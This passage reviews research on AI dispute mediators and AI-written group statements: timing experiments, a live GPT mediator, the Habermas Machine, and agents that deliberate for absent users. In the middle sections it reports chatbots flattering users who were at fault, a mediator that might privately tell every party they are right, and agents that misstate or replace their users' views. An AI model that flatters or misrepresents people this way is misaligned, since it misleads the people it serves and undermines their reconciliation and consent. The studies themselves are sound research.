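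Tan and colleagues set the mediator to speak after the fourth message, so they could not test timing. In *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?*, Hale, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied timing with the KODIS arguments over a basketball jersey. GPT-4 read 1,782 of them one exchange at a time and scored the need for a mediator from 1 to 10. It was not given the outcomes or the participants' later reports of frustration. Its scores averaged 5.5 in disputes where someone walked away and 3.2 in those that ended in a deal, and were higher when participants reported more frustration. But these averages include the last exchanges, when failure may have been obvious, so they probably overstate how well the model can predict it.

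The researchers then had 106 people compare GPT-4's interventions with those of novices recruited online, and 71 preferred GPT-4's. They rated its messages at 7.4 out of 10 for making a resolution more likely, against 6.3 for the novices', and its timing at 7.7 against 7.0. The comparison covered only 20 disputes in which GPT-4 and the novices had both chosen to speak, so it leaves out cases where a mediator should have stayed silent.

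Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CC-Mediation*, found that models timed interventions much less accurately. They used a language model to generate ten-turn conversations between people from different countries, with a disagreement about values starting at a randomly chosen turn. They then asked six models to name the turn at which a mediator should step in. The models were right 11 to 36 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for guessing, and tended to choose a turn by its position in the conversation rather than by what people had said. All six models are small or old by the standards of late 2026.

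The two results are compatible, because a model can detect that a dispute is going badly without identifying the message that started it. A real mediator might also do just as well speaking one message later. After Lee and colleagues trained three of the smaller models on 1,503 of the generated conversations, all three found the right turn more than 91 per cent of the time. This suggests that the generated quarrels begin in a recognisable way, which real ones may not.

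### Novices who acted like a model

Hale and colleagues also ran 98 live disputes in which two people argued and a third, again a novice, could step in to mediate. The novices made no measurable difference. The two sides reached a deal in 81 per cent of disputes where the mediator spoke and 77 per cent where the mediator stayed silent.

The researchers then asked GPT-4o when it would have spoken and compared its timing with the human mediator's. After each message, they took the difference between the number of times the model and the human had intervened so far, then added up these differences. If the human spoke after message 3 and the model would have spoken after message 5, the difference is 1 after messages 3 and 4 and 0 otherwise, for a total of 2.

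In the half of disputes where the mediator's timing differed most from the model's, 29 per cent ended with someone walking away, compared with 11 per cent in the other half. Hale and colleagues conclude that novices do better when they act like a language model. A simpler explanation is that some disputes are harder than others. In a calm dispute, the human and the model both stay silent, so the measured difference is zero, and the two sides will probably agree anyway. A long and bitter dispute gives the human and the model more chances to differ.

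Hale and colleagues also compared the mediators' reasons for speaking, leaving out disputes in which the human mediator stayed silent. The parties again walked away less often when the human's reasons matched the model's. Leaving out the silent cases avoids part of the problem, but an easy dispute could still make both a match and a deal more likely.

### Simulated disputants

Some researchers have replaced the disputants with language models, which lets them run thousands of mediations. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 14,000 simulated mediations based on 330 civil disputes from a database that China's Supreme People's Court publishes. When the parties had no particular strategy, all of them accepted the final proposal in 82 per cent of cases. The rate fell to 29 per cent when the researchers told one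 party to compete, and to 11 per cent when they told every party to compete. It rose to 99 per cent when they told every party to collaborate.

These figures mostly show that language models follow instructions, since a model told to put its own interests first will tend to refuse. More usefully, parties told to accommodate the other side accepted 97 per cent of the time, but their average satisfaction was only 53 out of 100, compared with 61 for parties that collaborated. A mediator that counted only acceptances would miss this difference. However, satisfaction was the hardest outcome to measure. When a language model rated it from the record of a mediation, its agreement with legal experts was only 0.36, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the experts agreed with one another no better.

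Li, Alnaibari and colleagues (2025), in *From Moderation to Mediation*, collected 737 hostile threads from Reddit. They added calming messages written by language models and had another model simulate the users' replies. The simulated users became less abusive but argued almost as much as before. Trends in the simulation also differed from those in an automatic judge's ratings of the mediators, so it is unclear which, if either, would predict how real users react.

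### A live dispute with an AI mediator

Hale and Gratch tested an AI mediator in live disputes between people and GPT-4o. They recruited 164 people in the United States to play the seller in the jersey dispute and 50 to act as mediators. GPT-4o always played the buyer. Each dispute had an AI mediator, a novice human mediator or no mediator. Sellers could earn up to $3 extra for a good deal but got no bonus if either side walked away. Human mediators could also earn up to $3 extra, depending on how much of the possible joint gain the two sides achieved.

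Every mediator, human or AI, could see how many points each side had assigned to each issue. A mediator in the shared flat would first have to find this out.

The AI mediator consisted of two language models. After each message from the buyer or seller, GPT-5 mini rated from 1 to 10 whether to intervene. Its instructions were almost identical to those for the human mediators and listed five reasons for stepping in:

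- The conversation has become hostile.
- The two sides are deadlocked.
- They misunderstand each other.
- One side is demanding something the other cannot possibly give.
- Someone has asked the mediator for help.

A rating above 7 triggered the larger GPT-5, which wrote the message. Hale and Gratch divided the work this way because the smaller model responds faster, so the disputants did not have to wait while GPT-5 prepared an unnecessary message. On average, the AI intervened 7.1 times per dispute and the human mediators 6.2 times.

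| Mediator | Disputes | Ended with someone walking away |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 47.3% |
| None | 59 | 54.2% |
| Human novice | 50 | 58.0% |

If the type of mediator made no difference, chance alone would produce gaps at least this large about half the time (p = 0.53). But the experiment was too small to detect a modest benefit. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the AI's effect, compared with no mediator, runs from about 25 percentage points fewer failures to 11 points more. If the true effect were the seven points observed, researchers would need about 800 disputes in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

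### Calmer messages

The AI had a clearer effect on the tone of the sellers' messages. GPT-4.1 divided the emotion in each message among several categories, in shares adding up to 1. For example, it scored one seller's furious refusal to give any refund as 0.9 anger and 0.1 neutral. Across the AI-mediated disputes, the average share of negative emotion (anger, fear and sadness) fell from 0.24 just before the AI spoke to 0.18 just after. Positive emotion (compassion and joy) rose from 0.09 to 0.14. Neither changed significantly after human mediators spoke.

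People often calm down after an outburst even if nobody intervenes. Hale and Gratch controlled for this well by having GPT-5 mini mark the points in the unmediated disputes where it would have stepped in. Negative emotion did not fall significantly after those points. The change in negative emotion differed significantly between the three groups (p = 0.01), but the evidence for a difference in positive emotion was weaker (p = 0.11).

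These results depend on how well GPT-4.1 recognises emotions. When 255 people rated a sample of 50 messages, the correlation between the model's labels and people's average ratings was 0.58 for anger, 0.44 for compassion and 0.32 for joy, but only 0.10 for sadness and 0.03 for fear, which are two of the three emotions in the negative total. When Hale and Gratch tested each emotion separately, the evidence was as strong for fear as for anger (p = 0.07 for each), but the fear labels were almost unrelated to people's ratings, so the experiment only suggests that the AI reduced anger.

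Labels can also be compared with how disputants said they felt. For KODIS, *Emotionally-Aware Agents for Dispute Resolution* (Rakshit, Hale and colleagues, 2025) found a correlation of 0.54 between GPT-4o's anger labels and the frustration that participants reported. The correlation was 0.29 for an older emotion classifier, partly because it tended to label messages as either joy or anger. Even a correlation of 0.54 leaves about 70 per cent of the variation in frustration unexplained. A mediator could use such labels to notice that Ana and Ben's conversation is getting heated, but it should ask Ana how she feels before telling Ben that she is angry.

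Calmer messages don't always mean progress, either. Hale and Gratch cite a survey in which most professional mediators said they encourage people to express emotion freely. They also cite researchers who argue that emotion helps reveal which values are at stake. If an AI steers Ana towards practical questions whenever she gets upset, her messages will become more polite, but Ben may never learn how much the noise affects her.

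### Better deals

Hale and Gratch also tested whether the AI helped people find trades. They compared the AI with the human novices on the buyer's and seller's combined points, counting a failed negotiation as zero. The AI's advantage appeared to grow with integrative potential, the measure of how differently the two sides rank the issues, but the result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056). Chance alone would produce a pattern this strong in about one experiment in 18. The pattern was significant for the seller's points (p = 0.04) but not for the buyer's (p = 0.16).

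This comparison leaves out disputes without a mediator, so it can't show that an AI mediator is better than none. Because failures to reach a deal count as zero, a higher score may come from reaching more deals rather than better ones.

Mediators could speak after every message. The AI used 38 per cent of these opportunities to propose a trade-off, compared with 7 per cent for the novices. In one message, it asked whether the two sides would accept either a return for a full refund, or a partial refund with the buyer keeping the jersey and both reviews updated. A typical human message said only that both sides would have to compromise. Concrete proposals could explain any increase in joint gains in the AI's disputes, but the experiment didn't test this.

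Proposing packages so often also changes the mediator's role. Hale and Gratch compare it to evaluative mediation, in which the mediator suggests solutions instead of only helping people talk. This may suit strangers disputing over a jersey, but in the flat, Ben might resent a package he had no part in designing.

### The missing comparisons

Using a program as the buyer made the experiment easier to control, but GPT-4o seems to have been a tougher opponent than most people. More than half of the disputes without a mediator failed, compared with about 18 per cent in KODIS, even though walking away earned people a bonus only in KODIS. The AI mediator may also have succeeded partly by persuading the AI buyer, which would raise the scores without showing that it can persuade people.

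The human mediators were also a weak comparison. The disputes they mediated failed slightly more often than those with no mediator, so an AI could outperform them and still be of little use. A trained mediator might have known when to stay quiet or speak to one side alone.

The participants also had little to lose. The seller's shop and the sick nephew were made up, and no one could miss out on more than $3. No experiment described here can show whether an AI mediator would help Ana and Ben. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign real disputes between two people to an AI, a trained human mediator or no mediator. They would also need to check months later whether the agreements had held, because roommates have to live with theirs every night.

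### Preparing one person for the talks

Professional mediators took part in the experiments by Bergen and Kraus, but only to prepare one person for a negotiation. Many mediators skip this preparation. Bergen and Kraus cite a survey of more than 1,000 mediators in which 34 per cent in civil cases and 61 per cent in family cases had no substantial conversation with the parties before the first session.

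Their system has four modules, all running on GPT-4o:

1. **Prediction.** This module reads the person's messages and estimates 11 things about them, including their priorities, their emotional state and how cooperative they are.
2. **Dialogue.** Using these estimates, this module asks questions about what the person wants, where they could be flexible and how the other roommates might see things. Its instructions forbid it to offer solutions.
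3. **Critic.** This module checks each message before the person sees it and can reject it, for example because it repeats an earlier question or asks two at once.
4. **Summary.** After the conversation, this module writes a report for the human mediator.

In the first study, 38 students played Chloe's part in the roommate dispute. Twenty talked to the AI for eight to ten minutes and 18 talked to a human mediator. Afterwards, both groups trusted their mediator more and felt more confident that everyone could benefit. Neither group felt significantly better prepared to understand the other roommates.

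In Bergen and Kraus's study, the prediction module estimated the students' preferences more accurately than the professional mediators did. Its root mean square error, a measure that gives extra weight to large mistakes, was 0.61, compared with 0.95 for the mediators. The module may have done better partly because it had only one job, while the mediators also had to keep a conversation going. The study didn't test whether the module could also predict which offers a student would accept.

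The AI also flattered students more. It affirmed what they had said in 36.6 per cent of its messages, about twice the rate of the human mediators, and several students found it too positive. Students also rated how important each issue was to them before and after the conversation. On average, the issues became slightly more important to those who talked to the AI and less important to those who talked to a person. People have less to trade when every issue matters more to them, so the AI may have made agreement harder while making students feel better prepared.

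Bergen and Kraus suspected that the flattery was responsible, so they instructed the dialogue module to limit its praise, challenge vague answers, and ask what the student would do if the roommates saw things differently or the plan failed. They also let the critic reject messages that only reassured the student. Another 22 students used this version.

| | AI, first version | Human mediators | AI, revised version |
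|---|---|---|---|
| Messages affirming the student | 36.6% | 18.9% | 16.8% |
| Messages the critic rejected | 2.6% | – | 22.2% |
| Change in importance of issues | +0.20 | −0.36 | not reported |
| Trust in mediator, out of 5 | 2.80 to 3.47 | 3.09 to 3.73 | 3.00 to 3.41 |
| Confidence in negotiating, out of 5 | 3.53 to 3.87 | 2.91 to 3.82 | 3.68 to 4.41 |

The critic rejected few messages in the first study because it judged them one at a time, and a single reassuring message is usually harmless. The problem was the total amount of reassurance, so Bergen and Kraus recommend monitoring the whole conversation.

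The revised instructions clearly reduced the flattery, but their other effects are less clear because the study doesn't report whether the issues still became more important to the students. Trust increased less than before, and the increase was no longer statistically significant. The mediator's greater frankness may explain this, as Bergen and Kraus suggest, but with 22 people it may also be chance. The dialogue module was also instructed not to mention that it was an AI unless asked, so students who knew they were talking to an AI might have trusted it less.

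None of the students went on to negotiate, so the studies show how people felt after ten minutes of preparation, but not whether the preparation led to better agreements.

### Flattery and the wish to make up

Larger experiments support the worry about flattery. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to agree with or flatter their users too much. They first gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models endorsed what the poster had done in 51 per cent of cases on average.

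The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four such quarrels and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their actions. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. The table shows the effect of endorsement compared with criticism.

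| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined quarrel, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

Repairing the conflict meant apologising, taking the first step or changing one's own behaviour. Participants also wrote letters to the other person. Those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault in 75 per cent of the letters, compared with 50 per cent for those who had received endorsement. Neither the tone of the reply nor whether people were told it came from a human or an AI made a significant difference to these judgements. Endorsing replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, which may explain part of the effect.

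Participants nevertheless rated the flattering replies as better, placed more trust in the AI that wrote them, and were 13 per cent more willing to use it again. This is a problem for studies that judge a mediator by how much people trust it, as Bergen and Kraus partly did. If Ana gives her highest ratings to the mediator that always takes her side, a developer who trains the system on those ratings will make it worse at mediating.

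Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read replies meant to be neutral as mild approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people more willing to apologise, rather than flattery making them less so. More apologies are not always better. In the live chats, nobody had established who was at fault, so a chatbot that criticised someone who had been treated badly might have persuaded them to make an apology they did not owe. Cheng and colleagues also measured only intentions and did not follow people to see whether they reconciled.

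A mediator hears from both sides, so it can flatter both of them. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, tested whether chatbots do this. They used 1,000 conflicts from the same Reddit forum, each written from two points of view, once as the person readers had cleared and once as the person at fault. Four chatbots read the two versions in separate conversations and judged each time whether the writer was to blame.

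DeepSeek cleared both writers in 82.3 per cent of the conflicts when Klem and Peters used the programming interface for developers, but in only 43 per cent when they used the public chat website. The public versions of the chatbots were generally worse for most other kinds of flattery they measured, such as softening criticism. Developers therefore need to test a mediator in the form that people will use. The chatbots could only answer that the writer was or was not at fault. They could not ask to hear the other side, as a good mediator would, so clearing both writers may sometimes have been a reasonable response to two one-sided stories.

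Bergen and Kraus plan to run their system for every party to a dispute at the same time. If it privately told the roommates Ana, Ben and Chloe that each was being reasonable, all three would arrive at the talks less willing to give way, and none would know the others had been told the same. A developer could test for this in advance by giving the system opposing accounts of invented quarrels, as Klem and Peters did. Detecting it in a real dispute would require comparing the three conversations, which the roommates may have expected to stay private.

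## Experiments with AI-written group statements

A mediator can also help a group by writing a text that all its members can accept, such as a house rule, a party platform or a recommendation to a government. In caucus mediation, the mediator hears from each member privately before drafting a proposal. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested an AI system that does this for small groups discussing British politics. The system is called the Habermas Machine, after the theorist Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree.

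### How the Habermas Machine works

The system consists of two models, both based on Chinchilla, a language model from Google DeepMind. The larger one writes statements. The smaller one, a personal preference model, uses a member's written opinion to predict how much that person would agree with a given statement. The researchers trained it on earlier participants' rankings, using a Bradley–Terry model. Its only information about a new member is the opinion that person has just written.

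Groups of about five people spent roughly 15 minutes on each question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

1. Each member privately writes an opinion, 65 words long on average.
2. The larger model drafts 16 candidate statements based on the opinions.
3. The preference model predicts how each member would rank the candidates.
4. A voting rule called the Schulze method combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce several winners.
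5. The members rank these winners themselves, and the same rule selects the group's statement.
6. Each member privately criticises the statement. The system uses the criticisms to draft new candidates, holds another predicted vote, and shows the winners to the members, who rank them.
7. The members say whether they prefer the first statement or the revised one.

*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) says that the machine infers members' preferences instead of asking for them. This is true of the 16 candidate statements, but the members themselves vote on the finalists.

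### A worked vote

Suppose the three roommates use the system to write a rule about weeknight guests, and the preference model predicts these rankings, where 1 is best:

| Statement | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guests on weeknights | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Guests on any night | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Decide week by week | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Guests on two weeknights, until ten | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The Schulze method compares the statements in pairs. Ben and Chloe prefer the two-night rule to a ban, Ana and Chloe prefer it to guests on any night, and Ana and Ben prefer it to deciding week by week. The method selects the two-night rule because it wins all three comparisons by two votes to one. If the roommates had voted only for their favourites, the rule would have received no votes, because it is nobody's first choice.

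In a group of three, a statement that nobody ranks first can win only if there are at least four statements. With only three statements, at least two members would share a favourite among the other two, and that favourite would win.

Sometimes no statement beats all the others, for example when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The Schulze method then uses chains of victories, measuring each chain's strength by its narrowest win. It also prevents identical statements from splitting the vote, which is useful because a language model may express one idea in several ways.

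Voting avoids comparing the strength of different people's preferences, which can't be done reliably with a preference model's scores. But it also ignores how much the rule matters to each person. Ana's ranking would count the same whether weeknight guests mildly annoyed her or kept her awake until two.

### Comparison with human mediators

The research involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one person in each to mediate. These mediators were not professionals, but they were trained and could earn a bonus for writing statements that the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time and the human's 44 per cent. This comparison did not include the criticism stage.

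The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words compared with 105, but participants endorsed them more strongly even after the researchers adjusted for length. A separate group of 155 raters found them clearer and more informative. The paper's summary also reports higher ratings for perceived fairness. The raters thought the machine's statements were less likely to reflect the writer's own opinion, but their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the group's views fairly or included the minority's.

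Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that the predicted vote contributed most to the machine's success. This is good evidence that predicting individual members' preferences helps the machine write statements they will endorse.

Participants' criticism also improved the statements. In three further experiments with 1,692 participants, people chose the revised statement over the first one 64 to 68 per cent of the time. To test whether they preferred it just because they had put more work into it, the researchers gave another 245 people statements from two versions of the machine, only one of which had received their criticisms. Participants ranked that version's statements higher.

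### Changes in agreement

The researchers also tested whether members agreed more about the issue itself after using the machine. They measured agreement as the difference between the percentages of a group on each side. A five-person group split three to two scores 20 points, and one split four to one scores 60.

In the three main experiments, agreement rose by 6 to 9 points on average, roughly equivalent to one person joining the majority in one of every five groups. In the first experiment, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23 to 39 per cent.

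Agreement did not rise among 372 people who rated one another's opinions without a mediator, so reading other people's views was not enough to bring them closer. But views converged by a similar amount whether groups preferred a human mediator's statement or the machine's. The increase in agreement may therefore come from caucus mediation in general, with AI making it faster.

### Minority views

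To measure how much weight a statement gave to each side, Tessler and colleagues used a language model to place every opinion and statement on a line between "agree" and "disagree". People in the minority made up 29 per cent of a group on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. The weight probably rose because the minority had more to criticise in the first statements. The measure is imperfect, since the positions it gave to opinions explained only 41 per cent of the variation in how people rated their own views.

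Members' own views still tended to shift towards the majority. The majority grew in 29 to 32 per cent of discussions and the minority in 20 to 26 per cent. The researchers found no sign that members shifted because they had seen more statements favouring the majority.

These averages don't protect the minority in any particular group. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues object in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) that the Schulze method lets even a slight majority override everyone else. If three of five members rank a statement first, it wins even if the other two rank it last.

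They propose a proportional veto instead. A group of members can block a statement if

share of statements they all prefer to it > 1 − their share of the members.

Two members of a group of five make up 40 per cent of it, so they can block a statement if they agree that more than 60 per cent of the alternatives are better. To choose a statement, the system draws a large set of candidates, then repeatedly picks a member at random and removes that member's least favourite until one is left. With enough candidates, this very probably finds a statement that no subgroup can block by more than a small margin.

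Chooi and colleagues tested the idea on preferences that ChatGPT generated for invented people. The Schulze method sometimes chose statements that fell well short of the veto standard. Language models that wrote a common-ground statement directly did well, but did much worse when poorly matched to the population.

*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (Blair and Larson, 2025) describes a system that applies a fairness rule as it writes a group statement. A separate language model represents each member and scores possible statements by how likely it would be to write them. The system then searches word by word for the statement with the highest minimum score across members, a rule from bargaining that favours the worst-off member. On this kind of score, the method served the least satisfied member better than the Habermas Machine did. However, a high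 score may not mean that the person would accept the statement.

A group can also publish more than one statement. *Generative Social Choice* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) develops a system for choosing a set of statements that represents the group proportionally. This avoids hiding a minority view inside a compromise, but the roommates would still need to agree on one rule about guests.

### The citizens' assembly

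Most participants in the 2024 study came from an online recruitment service. To test the machine on a more representative group, Tessler and colleagues recruited 200 people who matched the British population by age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. They met online for three weekly one-hour sessions and discussed nine questions. Unlike most citizens' assemblies, this one had no expert testimony.

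Agreement within groups rose again. The researchers also found some evidence that different groups moved in the same direction on five of the nine questions. For example, support for reducing the prison population rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent. Views on Brexit did not change.

Such shifts would be worrying if they came from the language model's own political leanings. The researchers found no significant link between how far the statements leaned to one side and how many people moved that way (p = 0.15), but a small effect is still possible. Every group used the machine, so it is also unknown what the same people would have concluded without it.

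### Agents that take part for absent users

The Habermas Machine requires every member to read, write and vote. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) removed this requirement on a public website where an AI agent takes part in discussions for its user. The agent interviews the user, keeps notes on their views, and writes opinions from those notes. It can also propose group statements, and it ranks the ones that other agents propose. The Schulze method selects the winning statement, which can change whenever someone joins or edits their agent's work.

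By the time of the report, the site had 159 agents and 2,404 opinions on 140 topics. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes had an average similarity score of 0.745, compared with 0.649 for those they wrote after interviewing users about the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words. These similarities suggest that the language model's usual output on a topic was partly replacing the users' views, although only 33 opinions came from topic interviews.

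Users could correct anything their agents wrote, but only 8 of 91 revised an opinion. The others may have been satisfied or may never have checked. If Ben didn't check and his agent told his flatmates that he didn't mind a guest curfew, he might not find out until the rule took effect.

Agents may also agree too easily. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) describes a test in which each agent started a group discussion with the answer a real participant had given beforehand. Only 24 per cent of the human groups reached full consensus, while the agent groups did so far more often. The task had a correct answer, unlike most political questions, but the result is a reason not to treat agreement between agents as agreement between the people they represent.

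### Agreement on wording

Ana and Ben might both endorse the statement "Guests are welcome if they respect everyone's sleep" and still argue the next time someone rings the doorbell at eleven at night. Maximising endorsement can favour vague wording like this, because a precise rule gives people more to reject. Tessler and colleagues accept that in large groups this could produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance".

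Data from Habermolt support the concern. Two language models acting as judges rated the website's winning statements at 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how ready they were to put into practice, where 2 meant a direction without specifics. Statements from a language model told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9. It is less clear whether being specific reduces support. The judges also compared these statements, on behalf of each user, with ones from a basic prompt. One judge favoured the specific statements in only 26 per cent of the comparisons that gave a clear result, but the other did so in 87 per cent.

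Some critics reject the aim of reaching consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that Habermas never wanted people to organise deliberation around that aim, so a machine that optimises for consensus may work against the free discussion he valued.

Tessler and colleagues reply that common ground doesn't have to mean shared beliefs. A statement can record that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another, which gives the group an agenda for a later vote or negotiation. This is a good reply if the system writes such statements, but rewarding it for endorsement doesn't ensure that it will. In the 2024 experiments, participants said the final group statement expressed their current view better than their original opinion did in 67 per cent of rounds, so many found more in it than polite wording. But the researchers surveyed them straight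 after the discussions, and nobody had to act on the statement. In a stricter test, each member would apply the statement to specific cases, such as a guest who misses the last train, and the researchers would check whether the answers match.

### The reasons behind a ranking

The preference model produces only a score for each statement, so it could predict that Ana would rank a ban on weeknight guests first, but not whether she was worried about her sleep or the hot water bill.

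The larger model's input includes the reasons people write down, so it can propose a curfew if Ana mentions her alarm clock. Her criticisms of a draft give it more information about what is wrong. But the system doesn't ask questions or check facts. If Ana never mentions when she gets up, it has no basis for suggesting that she tell Ben, which might solve the problem.

Tessler and colleagues suggest asking a member for more information when the preference model's predictions are uncertain, and showing people the predictions so they can correct them. They also acknowledge that the machine relies on people being honest. Someone who learns how it works could exaggerate their opinion to pull the statement towards their side.

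### Members who never talk to each other

Participants in the 2024 experiments never spoke to one another. *Computation and Deliberation*, published in *Communications of the ACM*, argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships involved in democratic discussion. For roommates, an apology or a willingness to listen may matter more than the wording of a house rule.

Tessler and colleagues agree that private mediation may do little to build trust and empathy, and that a policy may be hard to carry out without them. But they argue that privacy lets people express unpopular views, and report that participants often said they had learned about other viewpoints and almost never felt unwanted pressure to change their minds. They say it is still unclear whether people need to meet for an agreement to last. Some people may also refuse to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026)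 reports a study in which people were less willing to join a discussion run by AI, especially if they were already sceptical of the technology.

AI can instead prepare people to talk to each other. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,173 Americans to one of three activities before a text discussion in groups of three. Some spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing alone, and the rest watched an unrelated video.

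The researchers scored the discussions on qualities such as giving reasons, respecting counterarguments and seeking consensus. Groups that had used the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than those that had watched the video, and 0.27 higher than those that had reflected alone. An average chatbot group would therefore score higher than about 62 per cent of the video groups. The benefit was greatest in groups whose members disagreed. People who had used the chatbot also reported more empathy for those with opposing views.

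The same language model ran the chatbot and scored the discussions, so its scores may have favoured a style that participants picked up from the chatbot. Li and colleagues checked the scores against another model's and against human ratings of 108 messages, and found good agreement.

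## Use in practice, privacy and manipulation

Most experiments with AI mediators fix the issues in advance and end when people sign an agreement or walk away. Working mediators first have to find out what a dispute is about, and some count it a success if two colleagues can get along again without signing anything. For *MedAIting with the Mediators*, Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 professional mediators, 16 in the United States and 5 in the United Arab Emirates, for about an hour each. One explained that someone who asks for a lower room temperature may really be upset about an uncle who died of pneumonia, which a program that recorded only the request would miss.

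### Where mediators want help

| Use for AI | Mediators interested, out of 21 |
|---|---|
| Support during a session without taking over | 16 |
| Live notes and suggested questions | 10 |
| Drafting the agreement | 8 |
| Charts of each side's position | 6 |
| Drafting the agenda | 4 |

Drafting can take seven hours in a complicated case, such as when two people will keep owning a house together and decide years later whether to sell it. The counts come from open conversations, so a mediator who never mentioned a use might still welcome it.

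The mediators disagreed about whether AI should give advice. One divorce mediator wanted it to tell clients how likely they were to do better elsewhere, because she felt unable to tell them herself. Another had seen talks stall after an AI suggested a settlement figure that became an anchor, a number that pulls later offers towards it.

In a case from the Program on Negotiation's *AI Mediation*, a landlord wanted $550,000 in a lease dispute, and the guarantor refused to pay more than $120,000. The mediator, Myer Sankary, asked ChatGPT for a figure and kept it secret. Both sides agreed to accept it if they remained stuck, then resumed bargaining and settled at $270,000, $5,000 less than ChatGPT had recommended. Neither side could anchor on a number it hadn't seen, and neither seems to have wanted a chatbot to decide. A secret number from any other source might have worked just as well.

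### Whose values come first

Garcia Ayala and colleagues imagined three AI agents for difficult cases the mediators had described, then worked out how each could fail. They call one of the main problems the prioritisation challenge. An agent has to rank the values of the lead mediator, any co-mediator, the parties, the institution hosting the talks and the client who pays, and every ranking will disadvantage somebody.

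In one case, two groups of students kept fighting violently. The mediator brought in a junior colleague who shared a language and culture with one group. The colleague chatted to that group in Spanish slang and began telling them off, and the other group withdrew. An agent that checked the mediators' neutrality would have flagged the slang. Garcia Ayala and colleagues think flagging it would have been a mistake, because the slang built rapport, but the senior mediator thought his colleague had ruined the talks. The agent could not have corrected one mediator without siding with the other.

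Another imagined agent screens for domestic violence and stops the talks if the risk is too high. But a divorce mediator described clients who knowingly give up legal rights to get out of a violent marriage quickly, and this agent would prevent them from doing that. Letting the talks continue every time would also be dangerous, and some existing screening tools detect only 30 per cent of domestic violence cases.

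Human mediators face the same conflicts of interest, especially when one side pays them. But a developer who sells one agent to thousands of mediators sets the ranking for all their cases. If customers pay per agreement, the agent may come to favour quick deals and the people who can decide fastest. Garcia Ayala and colleagues suggest narrower tasks, such as searching a session for signs of coercion when the mediator asks. They have not built or tested any of these designs.

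### Services in use in late 2026

Most AI tools for mediation assist a human mediator. The American Arbitration Association's *AI in the Mediation Room* describes a dispute over three highway contracts, with 60,000 pages of documents and talks that had stalled for more than a year. The mediator used AI to find the most valuable disagreements and the points on which the sides were closer to agreement than they sounded. The mediator then used these to write up to ten questions for each side, which both could amend before exchanging them. The contractor had claimed more than $34 million and settled for $20 million after two days of mediation. It is impossible to tell how much the AI contributed without a similar case for comparison.

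AI has a larger role in arbitration, where a neutral person decides the case. The American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR® to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution* (2025) announced a program that drafts decisions in construction disputes argued entirely in writing. A human arbitrator checks each draft before issuing the decision. According to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*, the association expects the program to shorten cases from 60–75 days to 30–45.

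Some services help only one side. In March 2026, the American Arbitration Association (2026) launched a simulator that shows a single party how an arbitrator might decide its case. In New Zealand, the company Reso sells a service that assesses workplace disputes and suggests responses. *Reso launches AI dispute platform for New Zealand HR* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes the service as designed for HR and management teams. An employee with a grievance may have nothing comparable. On 4 December, Resolution.inc (2026) announced a platform on which businesses, customers and AI agents can settle disputes.

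Most rules about disclosure are professional guidance. The Virginia Courts' *Best Practices for the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Technology* advises mediators to disclose the technology they use, get everyone's informed consent and let people opt out of the mediation if they are uncomfortable. *AI in the Mediation Room* adds that mediators should say what data the tools will process, avoid letting confidential data be used to train outside models, and check every output before using it. In April 2026, two organisations for online dispute resolution issued guidance for judges, mediators and arbitrators. According to UMass Amherst (2026), it extends standards that the International Organization for Standardization adopted in 2025. In June, the American Bar Association and two other bodies were still reviewing their model standards for mediators.

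### What a mediator knows about both sides

Thirteen of the 21 mediators said they used private caucuses, where people can admit things they would not say in front of the other side. A program that held such meetings with everyone would learn each person's walk-away point, fears and loyalties.

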